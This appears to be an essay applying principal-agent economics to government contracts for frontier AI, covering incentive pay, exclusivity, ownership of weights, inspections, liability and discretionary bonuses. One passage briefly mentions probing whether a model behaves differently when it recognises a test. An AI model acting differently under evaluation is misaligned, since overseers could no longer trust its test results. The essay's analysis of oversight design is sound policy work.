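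Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to its filing, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million, the two-year ceiling of its Pentagon award, in about 26 hours. OpenAI's revenue is less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that an unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's revenue had reached $50 billion a year, and that the company declined to comment. If that figure is right, the Pentagon award is worth at most 0.2 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue.

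The incentive depends on how much *extra* revenue a better model brings, which is probably also large. A 1 percent rise in sales would bring Anthropic about $680 million a year at the third-quarter rate. The contractor in the earlier example, with its bonus of $10 million per test point, would need to gain 68 points to earn as much. Revenue overstates the reward, since serving more customers costs money, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text the model processes, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains, so its income responds quickly to how useful customers find the model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) connects the company's slower growth in the third quarter with a period when the practical quality of its models was weaker relative to its rivals'.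 He also mentions problems over data retention.

A company's owners can choose to forgo some of this money. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote, so outside shareholders cannot force them to pursue every sale. But competition may push even a developer willing to forgo money toward capability work. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will not slow development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors.

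The threat of losing public business is also weak when that business is so small. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by telling government bodies to give up the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters. A buyer probably can't influence a developer much through the next contract either.

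### Limit what else the contractor may do

If the buyer cannot outbid private customers, it can try to keep the contractor away from them. Holmström and Milgrom analyse this kind of restriction using an office employee who divides her time between the employer's work and personal business, such as private phone calls. The employer can ban an activity but cannot easily limit how much time she spends on one it allows. She continues each permitted activity until another hour on it earns no more than another hour of the employer's work. They conclude in Proposition 3 that the employer should allow an activity only if the time she would spend on it yields more per hour than it would in the employer's work.

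Suppose each of a developer's teams is worth $10 million a year to a public project. If n teams do commercial work instead, they earn the developer 16n − n² million dollars. If the buyer pays a flat fee, the developer moves eight teams to commercial work, because moving a ninth would not raise its earnings. The eight teams earn $64 million but would have been worth $80 million to the project, so the buyer should ban the commercial work. If the buyer instead paid $6 million for each team assigned to the project, the developer would move only five. Those teams would earn $55 million commercially, compared with the $50 million they would be worth to the project, so the buyer should allow the commercial work.

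So an employer who offers weak performance pay should also set strict rules. According to Proposition 4, when performance becomes harder to measure, the employer should both weaken the bonus and restrict more outside activities. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain bureaucracy, where rigid rules make up for the lack of performance pay. They also show that an activity's value is a poor guide to whether the employer should allow it, because a very valuable activity may draw so much of the worker's attention that the employer should ban it. Selling AI services is an activity of this kind.

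In an AI contract, the rule could be an exclusivity clause, under which the developer agrees not to sell the project's model, or models derived from it, for some number of years. In the base example, this would remove the outside return and bring safety effort back up from 0.33 to 0.67. It would also eliminate the contractor's outside profit, which is 0.50 after the cost of the extra effort. The buyer could have claimed some of that profit by paying a lower fee. When a unit of safety effort is worth two units of capability effort, the buyer's benefit is 2.00 with or without the ban, so the ban causes a net loss of 0.50. The ban is worthwhile only when safety effort is worth more than 3.5 times as much as capability effort. At six to one, the ratio for the official who feared a $3 trillion loss, it adds a net 0.83.

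No leading developer would give up all its private business for a contract of the present size. A more realistic contract would require a ring-fenced unit, with its own staff, chips and managers, that works only on the public project. The parent company could continue to sell its other models. The buyer would have to check that the parent did not borrow the unit's chips or its best people. Computing logs would help with checking the chips, and might let the buyer limit private work instead of banning it. In the example with the teams, the best limit under a flat fee is three teams on private work, where they would earn $39 million instead of the $30 million they would be worth to the project.

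It is harder to restrict the use of ideas than the use of chips. An engineer who learns on the public project how to make training more efficient can use that knowledge when she returns to the parent company. Her wealth may also depend on the parent. The Paypers expects Anthropic's stock market listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Even in a unit with flat pay, some staff would still gain when a useful method reached the commercial side. The buyer could require staff to sell their shares before joining, but many of the best people would probably decline.

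### Give the safety work to someone else

The buyer can also divide the work between contractors. Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer with many small tasks and two equally able workers. Under Proposition 5, the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. If both workers' pay depends on the same noisy result, the employer has to compensate both for the risk. With rσ² at 0.5 and a rate of 1, the employer pays a risk premium of 0.25 with one worker and 0.50 with two, for the same amount of work.

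This seems to conflict with the common safety engineering principle that important systems need more than one check. If two independent reviewers each miss 20 percent of the flaws in a model, together they miss only 4 percent. In the proposition, the two workers' efforts simply add up, so a second reviewer has no special value. A buyer can keep both reviews and still follow the proposition by treating each review as a separate task and making one party responsible for it. If the developer and the reviewer shared responsibility for "safety" as a whole, they could blame each other after an accident.

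Under Proposition 6, the employer should give all the easily measured tasks to one worker and all the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, even though the workers are identical. It can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks, because that worker has none. For AI, this would mean paying one contractor a bonus for capability work and a separate contractor a flat fee for safety work.

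In the base example, separating the work removes the interaction between the tasks. The best capability bonus rises from zero to 0.67, capability effort from 0.67 to 1.67 and safety effort from 0.67 to 1.00, while the surplus grows from 2.67 to 4.33. Some of the gain arises because a second company brings its own people. An outside return on capability also no longer reduces safety effort. But the safety contractor still does only the one unit of work it is willing to do without a bonus, compared with an ideal of three. The buyer should therefore, as Besley and Ghatak's model suggests, choose an organisation that cares about the work, such as a public institute or a non-profit laboratory.

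All of this depends on whether safety work can be separated from building the model, and much of it probably cannot. Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks. A factory worker paid by the piece can always work faster and less carefully, and no employer can hire one person for the speed and another for the care. Similarly, developers make many safety decisions while they train the model, such as which data to use, which odd results deserve attention and when to stop a run. In the story of the eighteen-month project, the engineer noticed the strange behaviour because she was present during training. A safety contractor that received the finished model might never have seen it.

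Some safety work is easier to separate. An outside team can try to steal the weights, look for ways to misuse a finished model or study its internal workings. Suppose half the value of safety effort comes from such work and half from work that only the developer can do. In the base example, the developer's remaining safety work would then be worth as much per unit as its capability work, and the best bonus would be 0.36, about halfway between the rates for no separation and complete separation. The developer's own safety effort would fall from 0.67 to 0.42. With an outside return of 0.5 as well, that effort would fall to 0.09. Handing some safety work to another organisation therefore does little to protect the work that stays with the developer.

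Separating the tasks could also weaken the developer's motivation to work on safety. Its engineers might reasonably think that a well-funded outside team was handling safety, and so raise fewer doubts. The safety contractor therefore needs people at the developer's site during training, with access to the records and the right to ask for a pause. Even then, those people would depend on the developer's staff to tell them where to look.

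### Decide who owns the weights

The buyer could own the model instead of using an exclusivity clause to restrict what the developer may do with it. In Proposition 2, Holmström and Milgrom compare employees, who use equipment that belongs to someone else, with independent contractors, who own theirs. Both produce output, which the employer can measure, and look after the equipment, whose change in value nobody can measure well. Whoever owns the equipment gains when its value rises.

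If the employer owns the equipment, a bonus on output would lead the worker to neglect it, so the best contract is a fixed wage. If the worker owns it, she already has a reason to look after it and may be too careful with it, so she also needs a strong bonus on output. The first arrangement, employment, is better when output is hard to measure, when the value of the equipment is unpredictable or when the worker dislikes risk.

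Holmström and Milgrom cite fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit bonus. The pattern fits the theory well, but it could have other explanations, such as different kinds of people choosing the two jobs.

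In an AI project, the valuable equipment is the model's weights. A flat fee is the right pay for a contractor who uses the buyer's equipment, so it is a poor match for a developer that owns the weights. Owning them gives the developer a reason to favour capability, even though the fee does not.

A restaurant franchisee who neglects her kitchen loses money when it breaks down, but a developer that neglects the risk of a catastrophe may never lose anything, because the weights would keep their commercial value until the catastrophe happened. Ownership therefore encourages a developer to protect what its customers pay for, which is only part of safety. This weakens the argument for leaving the weights with the contractor.

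But public ownership is only a partial solution. The developer would keep its methods and experienced staff, and might train a similar model for its private customers within months. Public ownership also works only if the developer believes the rights will stay public. Under Forethought's plan, for example, member countries could later vote to transfer the rights to a private company. If the developer thought it had a 50% chance of receiving rights worth 1 per unit of capability effort, its expected outside return would be 0.5, as in the example at the start of this section.

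The stronger objection is that a government owning the weights could drop restrictions on their use without asking anyone. As long as Anthropic owned its models, it could refuse to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance. A buyer that takes ownership to protect safety therefore needs limits on how it uses the models, and a body outside the project that can enforce them.

### The owner also controls the savings

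Ownership also determines who decides what the contract leaves open. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) builds a theory of privatisation on this point and applies it mainly to private prisons. A prison contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less qualified guards, and no contract can fully specify how guards should treat prisoners.

The manager in their model can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, which also lower quality. A private owner paid a fixed price can cut costs without permission and keep everything it saves. It has to renegotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and it gets half the gain. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. Because the government can replace the manager and still use some of the ideas, the manager gets less than half of the net gain from either.

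In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of dollars. Spending e on finding savings cuts costs by 20√e but lowers quality by 12√e. Spending i on improvements raises quality by 20√i. The public manager receives a quarter of any net gain.

| Who decides | Spent on finding savings | Net gain from savings | Net gain from improvements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 16 | 16 | 100 | 116 |
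| Private owner | 100 | −20 | 75 | 55 |
| Public manager | 1 | 7 | 44 | 51 |

The private owner spends far too much on finding savings because it ignores the damage to quality. Its total is still slightly higher than the public manager's because it also makes more improvements. If the damage rose to 16√e, the private owner's total would fall to 15 and the public manager's would be about 45. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for public provision is strongest when hidden cost-cutting does serious damage and innovation matters little.

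Frontier AI could do serious damage, but innovation also matters enormously, so the theory does not settle who should build it. The theory also assumes that the private owner is paid a fixed price. A developer that bears only 22 percent of its costs, as in the earlier example, has much less reason to cut them. Reimbursing costs can therefore solve part of the problem while leaving the work with the private company.

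The theory also shows that owning a finished model's weights doesn't give a government control over how the model is trained. The developer could still decide, halfway through training, whether to spend a month investigating a strange result. To control that decision, the government would need authority over the training run and staff who understood the run well enough to use that authority.

### When customers want safety

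So far, the outside market has rewarded only capability. Private customers may also pay for safety, and if they do, commercial work could help the project. A bank, for example, does not want an assistant that leaks account details, and it can switch to another developer.

If private customers in the base example pay 0.5 for each unit of safety effort and 0.5 for each unit of capability effort, and the buyer pays a flat fee, the contractor does one unit of each. That is more of both than it would do without private customers, so an exclusivity clause could reduce safety. Private customers lower safety effort only if they reward it less than half as strongly as capability effort (the threshold is g, which is 0.5 here).

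Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled how such rewards might reach a developer. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers the loss of reputation. The agencies and the provider can both pay for more safety training. An agency's cost per unit of sales is

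c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the safety problem, k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, n is the amount the provider collects, ρ is how well the provider's data suit the agency's work, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, four times as much effective data halves the accident cost.

In the basic model, the provider bears none of the accident cost but still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer AI model is worth more to the agencies and the provider can negotiate a higher fee. Competition also leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, partly because each wants to take business from the others.

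The provider may spend too little on safety training, because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the gain. If bargaining power is equal, ρ is 0.5 and the provider charges subscription fees, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit, provided the agencies also collect some. If it charges by usage and has ten customers with moderately similar products, the share falls to about 17 percent. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, which costs more. This is a useful warning for AI developers, because many of their business customers pay by usage.

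Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and presents no data on how real customers behave. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI system less useful, which rules out one way safety and capability can compete. So Tsoy gives a good reason to expect some commercial investment in preventing visible accidents, but no good reason to expect it for rare disasters.

Anthropic's commercial success may not show that a focus on safety attracts customers. Its founders made safety the company's focus, and its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). But Daily Sabah attributes the company's steady stream of business customers to its early focus on coding. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety work, according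 to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

Public customers do not always ask for safety either. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found from contract papers that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Asking for a low refusal rate can be sensible if a model turns down harmless requests, but it does not reward caution. One Pentagon purchasing programme used to invite products that promoted a culture of responsible AI. This year it asked for technology to increase the lethality of the armed forces, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired.

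Strong customer demand for *visible* safety could even make hidden safety worse. If private customers pay well for polite chatbots and reliable legal advice, that work also competes for the engineers who could work on hidden safety. A safety researcher deciding whether to spend the next month on a chatbot that insults customers or on a flaw that might matter once in ten years would have a strong commercial reason to choose the chatbot.

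## Decide whether to pay for safety, inspect it or rely on judgement

In the options so far, the buyer protects safety work by keeping the reward for capability low or by separating safety work from competing work. More directly, the buyer could measure safety, even badly, and pay for it. This is probably the best alternative to weak rewards, since it seems odd for a buyer that cares most about safety to pay nothing for it.

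### Paying on a noisy measure

Suppose the buyer in the base example, where g is 0.5, also has a safety score. The score rises by one for each unit of safety effort and includes noise unrelated to the noise in the capability test. The noise term for the safety score is n, and the corresponding term for capability is 0.5. The buyer pays α1 per unit of measured capability and α2 per unit of measured safety.

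To get one more unit of capability effort without losing any safety effort, the buyer has to raise α1 by 1 and α2 by 0.5. Both increases add to the risk premium. At the best rates, the added premium equals what the extra unit is worth to the buyer minus what it costs the contractor. The same holds for one more unit of safety effort, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's general solution becomes two equations:

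1 − α1 = 0.5α1 + 0.5nα2

2 − α2 = 0.25α1 + nα2

Solving them gives

α1 = 1 / (1.5 + 1.375n) and α2 = 2.75 / (1.5 + 1.375n)

| Safety measure | Capability rate | Safety rate | Capability effort | Safety effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat fee) | 0 | none | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Very noisy (n = 4) | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 3.06 |
| As good as the capability test (n = 0.5) | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 3.92 |

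Even a safety measure eight times as noisy as the capability test raises the surplus by 0.39, or $39 million if one unit is $100 million. Better safety measurement also lets the buyer reward capability more strongly. Capability effort still falls, because the safety bonus draws people away from capability work and the capability bonus keeps only some of them there. With the noisy measure, the capability bonus adds little to the surplus. A buyer that paid only for safety, at a rate of 0.38, would still get a surplus of 3.04.

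Paying for safety also helps offset the effect of the outside return. If private customers pay 0.5 for each unit of capability effort, a contractor on a flat fee does only 0.33 units of safety work. The rates in the second row raise this to 0.76, slightly more than the 0.67 that an exclusivity clause would achieve, and the contractor keeps its private business.

The danger is trusting the measure too much. If the buyer believes n is 0.5 when it is really 4, and pays the rates in the last row, the surplus falls to 1.16, less than half of what a flat fee would give. For a large company that doesn't mind risk, the noise term mainly represents gaming, so most of this loss would be time spent making the safety score look good. Current safety measures are poor enough that a buyer should start with a low rate.

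### When the measure leaves something out

In the example, the safety score is noisy but responds equally to all safety work, whereas real scores respond to only some of it. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that paying on a measure that differs from what the buyer wants generally falls short of the ideal, even when the contractor does not mind risk.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, give a simple version of the model. Suppose an AI project runs into many safety problems. A unit of care on any of them is worth 1 to the buyer, and t units cost the contractor t²/2. The safety score covers half the problems. A unit of care raises the score by two points on a covered problem and by zero on an uncovered one, or one point on average. The contractor knows which problems the score covers.

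If the buyer pays 0.5 per point, the contractor does one unit of work on each covered problem, which is the ideal amount, and none on the rest. The average gain is 0.25 per problem, half of the possible 0.5. If the buyer pays 1 per point, the contractor does two units on each covered problem. That work is worth 2 and costs 2, so the whole gain disappears. The best rate is

α = 1 / (1 + V)

where V is the variance of the score's response from one problem to another. When a score covers a fraction f of equally valuable problems, this formula gives f. A score that covers 30 percent of them should carry a rate of 0.3, and it achieves 30 percent of the possible gain.

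The formula has the same form as the one-task formula, with V in place of rσ². Repeating the test averages out noise, which lowers σ², but it doesn't lower V because every run misses the same problems. A buyer can look for this distortion by keeping some unpaid safety tests that the contractor hasn't seen. If scores rise on the paid tests but not on the unpaid ones, the contractor is probably working more on the paid tests than on safety.

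Economists call the match between a measure and the buyer's aims *congruity*. Budde traces research on it to Feltham and Xie (1994) and notes that the issue does not arise in the one-task model. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* shows how congruity and noise together determine the surplus. It also shows that a common index of congruity depends on assumptions about the agent's costs. A safety test might therefore suit one developer better than another.

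An accurate measure can still have poor congruity. Baker and colleagues describe the food company Heinz, which paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them. The accounts recorded the earnings, but the early payments reduced the company's flexibility later.

In Baker's model, the contractor ignores the uncovered problems but would not have worked on them without the bonus either. A bonus can do more harm if the contractor would otherwise have done some of that work. Kaarbøe and Siciliani (2008), in *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance*, studied this case for doctors and hospitals that care about their patients. A health service can check whether a doctor tested a diabetic patient's blood, but not how well she explained the disease. Their best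 payment for a unit of verifiable quality is

p = B1 + B2 × (change in unverifiable quality / change in verifiable quality)

B1 and B2 are the values to patients of one more unit of each kind of quality, and the ratio shows how the two kinds change when the payment rises. As with the capability bonus, the payment should be below B1 if the two kinds compete and above it if they are complements.

When the verifiable and unverifiable parts compete, the best scheme can take three forms. If the unverifiable part is valuable enough and competes strongly enough, the buyer should pay nothing for the verifiable part. If the verifiable part matters more, a weak bonus for it is best. If unverifiable quality would quickly collapse anyway and the verifiable benefits are large, the buyer should pay the full value of the verifiable part and accept the minimum unverifiable quality. This resembles the earlier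 case where the best scheme jumps to a strong capability bonus for a developer with little motive of its own.

The base example can also describe two kinds of safety work, with tested safety in the role of capability and untested safety in the role of safety. If untested work is worth twice as much as tested work, the best bonus for tested safety is zero, and a rate of 0.67 again loses 0.41. So a buyer can make the same mistake between two kinds of safety work as between capability and safety. For instance, paying for a lower rate of harmful answers might take people away from investigating whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

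Kaarbøe and Siciliani's model qualifies the earlier advice. If untested safety work is worth more in an AI model that also passes its tests, a contractor that shares the buyer's concern will want to do both kinds of work. This can offset some of the competition between them for staff and justify a larger bonus. The added value makes no difference to a contractor that cares only about money.

### Inspecting the work

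The buyer can specify certain precautions and check whether the contractor took them, instead of scoring safety. For example, the buyer might require the contractor to record every unexpected result during training and investigate it before continuing. An inspector could then pick a week at random, read its logs and ask the engineers to explain any changes to the training data. In the story of the eighteen-month project, such an inspection would have had a fair chance of showing that nobody had investigated the strange behaviour.

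*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) shows when random checks of this kind are enough to make a contractor take care. In its model, taking care costs the contractor K. If the contractor doesn't take care, a visible accident follows with probability a. The buyer inspects with probability b, and an inspection always shows whether the contractor took care. The contractor loses its pay, F, if there is an accident or it fails an inspection, but owes nothing more.

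A careful contractor keeps F − K. A careless one keeps its pay only if it escapes both the accident and the inspector, so it expects (1 − a)(1 − b)F. Care is therefore worthwhile only if

F ≥ K / [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

This is a minimum. In the full model, the contractor also decides how hard to work on the product, and deterring it from neglecting both jobs at once may require more pay.

Suppose care costs $50 million and skipping it leads to a visible accident 2 percent of the time.

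| Chance of inspection | Smallest pay at stake that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $424 million |
| 25% | $189 million |
| 50% | $98 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

Pay alone may not be enough to make the agent take care. Fallah and Jordan study contracts that pay the agent a share of the buyer's reward. They prove that, without inspection, no such contract can make the agent take care if the chance of an accident is below the cost of care divided by the largest expected reward. If the most valuable version of the project is worth $2 billion, that limit is 2.5 percent, so the accident in this example is too rare for such a contract to work without inspection. The catastrophes that worry an AI buyer are probably far less likely.

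The table also assumes perfect inspectors. If an inspector notices skipped precautions only one time in five, a 50% chance of inspection deters no better than a 10% chance of inspection by a perfect inspector, and the minimum pay rises from $98 million to $424 million. If the inspector also wrongly fails a careful contractor one time in ten, the minimum pay rises to $735 million, because the incentive to be careful is weaker when being careful no longer guarantees the money.

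In Fallah and Jordan's model, the pay at stake depends on test scores because the agent receives a share of the reward. A public buyer can instead offer a generous fixed fee and withhold it if the contractor fails an inspection. The contractor then has a strong reason to take the precautions but earns nothing extra for capability, which is another argument for a generous fee.

Fallah and Jordan find that when inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays the contractor more. When taking care becomes more expensive, pay should also rise, but the best number of inspections can go up or down because the higher pay also encourages care. With several contractors and a limited number of inspectors, the buyer may do best to spend the whole inspection budget on those that are cheap to inspect and leave many of the others uninspected.

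A developer can gain by making itself difficult to inspect, for example by keeping poor records or claiming that every log contains trade secrets, because the buyer then offers better pay in place of inspections. The buyer should settle access, record-keeping and the inspectors' clearances before signing, while it can still choose another developer.

*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies a related arrangement in which the buyer pays for a closer look at the result. For example, a buyer of computer code can cheaply check whether it runs, and can pay an expert to read it. If the buyer may inspect results at random, the model has no best contract, because the buyer can always save money by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment. To motivate care that costs $50 million, the buyer could inspect 1 percent of the time and pay $5 billion for each passed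 inspection, or inspect 0.1 percent of the time and pay $50 billion.

No developer would believe such an offer, and no parliament would fund it. Garbuz and colleagues show that the problem goes away if the contractor is never paid more for passing an inspection than for not being inspected. This is a sensible rule for a public contract. The contractor would receive the normal fee unless an inspector found something wrong, so the buyer would never owe a huge prize for a passed inspection.

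Inspections work best for precautions that you can describe in advance. A developer can, for example, write a report on every odd result and still assign its least able staff to investigate them. If inspectors check only whether the reports exist, they are using another distorted measure. They need enough expertise to judge the reports' quality, and the buyer has to compete with developers to hire people with that expertise.

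### Making the contractor pay for harm

The buyer could also leave the precautions to the developer and make it pay for any harm. *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) shows that this can work well in principle. In the model, the developer chooses between high and low ethical alignment. The user cannot observe that choice but can observe the resulting benefit, π, and offers to pay the developer all of it minus a fixed charge. A developer that does not mind risk then makes the same choice it would make if the user could see its effort, because it receives every dollar that better alignment adds.

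The model has only one task, so a reward can't crowd out other work. It also assumes that the parties can observe all the benefit of good alignment and write it into the contract. For a public buyer, much of that benefit is avoiding disasters. To give the developer the right incentive, the payment would have to fall by $1 trillion after a $1 trillion disaster, so the developer would have to owe the buyer whatever part of that reduction exceeded the original payment.

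Liability law tries to do this after an accident, but damages, like fines, are limited by what the company owns. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $1 billion a year to society. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only a tenth of the damage, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to the developer, which will refuse to pay $200 million for it. If the possible loss were $10 billion, the same company could pay in full and its incentive would be right. (This assumes that courts can trace the harm to the developer.)

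This limit can apply even to the largest developers. Much of such a company's value depends on the sales that investors expect in future, and a disaster would destroy many of those sales, leaving less money to compensate victims.

Compulsory insurance could extend liability beyond the developer's own assets. Suppose the law requires cover of $500 billion. A careless developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a loss that large, and a careful one has a 0.05% chance. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, fair premiums would be $500 million and $250 million. The developer would therefore have an incentive to be careful before any accident, because it would save $250 million a year.

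This works only if the insurer can tell which developer is careful. If it can't and charges each of them $375 million, a developer saves nothing by being careful. By the earlier calculation, telling careful contractors from careless ones at these probabilities would take about 20,000 contract-years of accident records, so an insurer would have to judge the developers' practices directly, much as the buyer does.

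Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, weighs this moral hazard against the ways insurers reduce harm. Insurers can make the client bear part of each loss, monitor its behaviour, refuse cover or charge more for bad practices, and fund safety research. Insurance is safer than liability alone only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout notes that some insurers have failed, by underpricing risk to win business or by encouraging clients to hide information and treat compliance as a formality.

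Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. With ordinary product failures, the market and liability already give companies a reason to take care. He recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the leading developers jointly own. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' precautions. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because the risk stays with that company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

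A public buyer may weaken these incentives without meaning to, because a developer that does essential work for the government may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. Trout calls this *charity hazard*. The contract can say that the government will not pay, but the developer may doubt it, particularly if no other company could take over the project.

### Setting a minimum standard

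A buyer can set a minimum safety standard and reject any system that falls below it, which seems simpler than paying a bonus. But projects often involve several companies, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low standard for the wrong company can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, a developer builds a general AI system with safety level x, at a cost of c0x². A specialist company then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety to y, at a cost of c1(y − x)². The two companies share the product's revenue, which is proportional to y.

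In an invented example, both cost factors are 1, and the companies split revenue of 2y equally, where y is the final product's safety level. Without any standard, the developer chooses a safety level of x = 0.5, where a small increase would add as much to its costs as to its share of revenue. The specialist adds 0.5 for the same reason, which brings the final safety level to 1.

| Standard | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
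|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer at least 0.6, final product at least 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Holding the specialist to a standard of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that. Because the specialist must now reach 0.9 by itself, the developer can save money by no longer working on safety. The specialist also loses most of its profit.

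With suitable standards for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more. Each company receives only half of the revenue its own safety work creates, so without standards both do too little. The standards require each to do more, and each gains from the other's extra work. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over their shares instead of fixing an equal split. They find weak standards that apply only to specialists still backfire in a wide range of cases.

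A government can face this situation when one company supplies a model and another adapts it for an agency. It can also create the situation itself by giving part of the safety work to a separate contractor. If the contract sets a standard only for that contractor, the developer has less reason to deliver a safe model. The government should set a standard for both the model the developer delivers and the finished system.

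In the model, safety is a single number that everyone can measure, and a company that falls below the minimum standard faces strict penalties. In practice, a buyer can enforce a minimum only for what its tests cover. A standard also gives the contractor no reason to go beyond the minimum. It helps rule out a developer with almost no security or safety testing, but it doesn't encourage a good developer to spend a month investigating an unexplained result.

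### Relying on judgement

An expert can often recognise good work that no contract could define. An official who spends a year in the developer's offices may learn whether its engineers follow up strange results or find reasons to ignore them. She might be confident in her opinion but unable to prove it to a court. The buyer could let her award a bonus at her discretion, as officials do with award fees in some American government contracts.

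Baker and colleagues mainly study bonuses of this kind. In their model, the employer and the worker can both see how much the worker has contributed, but neither can prove it to an outsider. The employer promises a bonus for good work, but once the work is finished, it can save the money by claiming that the work was poor. A worker who expects this will not make the effort, so the bonus is useful only if the worker trusts the employer to pay.

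The employer's reason to be honest is that workers who have been cheated will not believe its promises again. If V is the yearly profit that depends on their trust, b the bonus and r the employer's yearly discount rate, losing the relationship costs V/r. The employer keeps its promise when this is at least as large as the bonus, which means

V ≥ r × b

In one of Baker and colleagues' numerical examples, an employer with a discount rate of 5 percent can credibly promise the ideal bonus. At 7 percent it can credibly promise only 89 percent of that amount. At 10 percent it cannot credibly promise any bonus, because a smaller bonus also reduces the worker's effort and makes the relationship less worth preserving.

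A government may have more trouble than a company here. Suppose a public buyer promises a discretionary safety bonus of $100 million a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the promise is believable if continued trust is worth at least $5 million a year. But there may also be a 25% chance each year that an election or a budget cut ends the programme. By Baker and colleagues' formula, the effective discount rate is then

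(0.05 + 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40

and trust would have to be worth $40 million a year. Multiyear funding would therefore make the bonus more believable, even if its size stayed the same.

Discretionary bonuses can work alongside measured ones. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' opinions of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Baker and colleagues find that the two kinds of pay can also undermine each other. An employer with a good objective measure loses less if its workers stop trusting it, because it can continue with measured pay alone.

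In another of their examples, with a discount rate of 8 percent, an employer cannot credibly promise any discretionary bonus if measured pay alone could achieve more than about 52 percent of the possible gain. Below about 24 percent, measured pay alone is too poor to keep the business going, so an employer that breaks its word loses everything. In that range, a better measure allows a larger discretionary bonus because it makes the relationship more valuable.

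Good capability tests could weaken a safety bonus in a similar way. If a government can get most of what it wants by paying for test scores, the developer has more reason to doubt that the government will keep a vague promise to reward care. The developer would have the most doubt about a government that seems to want capability above all.

The buyer can also use judgement to correct a measured bonus. Baker and colleagues consider an employer that decides, after seeing the results, how much weight to give the objective measure. A public buyer could reserve the right to reduce a bonus for test scores if its experts concluded that the model had memorised the answers. The contractor would again have to trust the buyer, which could save money by finding fault with a genuine improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend fixing part of the rate in advance, so that less money depends on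 the employer's discretion.

An official's judgement can also be wrong, because she may come to like the developer's engineers after working beside them every day, or may rely on them to explain what she is looking at. Baker and colleagues leave biased supervisors and the use of several evaluators to later work. Since an official doesn't keep the money she withholds, she may be less tempted than a private employer to cheat the contractor, but she also has little to gain from an argument with a powerful company. The more likely failure is that officials give every contractor nearly the full bonus every year.

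A government buyer could reduce the temptation to underpay by setting the bonus money aside at the start and giving any unearned part to an independent safety institute, because it would then save nothing by being unfair. Several evaluators, including some from outside the project, could give their marks separately and explain them in writing. They would still need the courage to give a low mark to a developer whose model had just achieved the best test scores in the world.

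## Check for distorted effort: evidence from other industries

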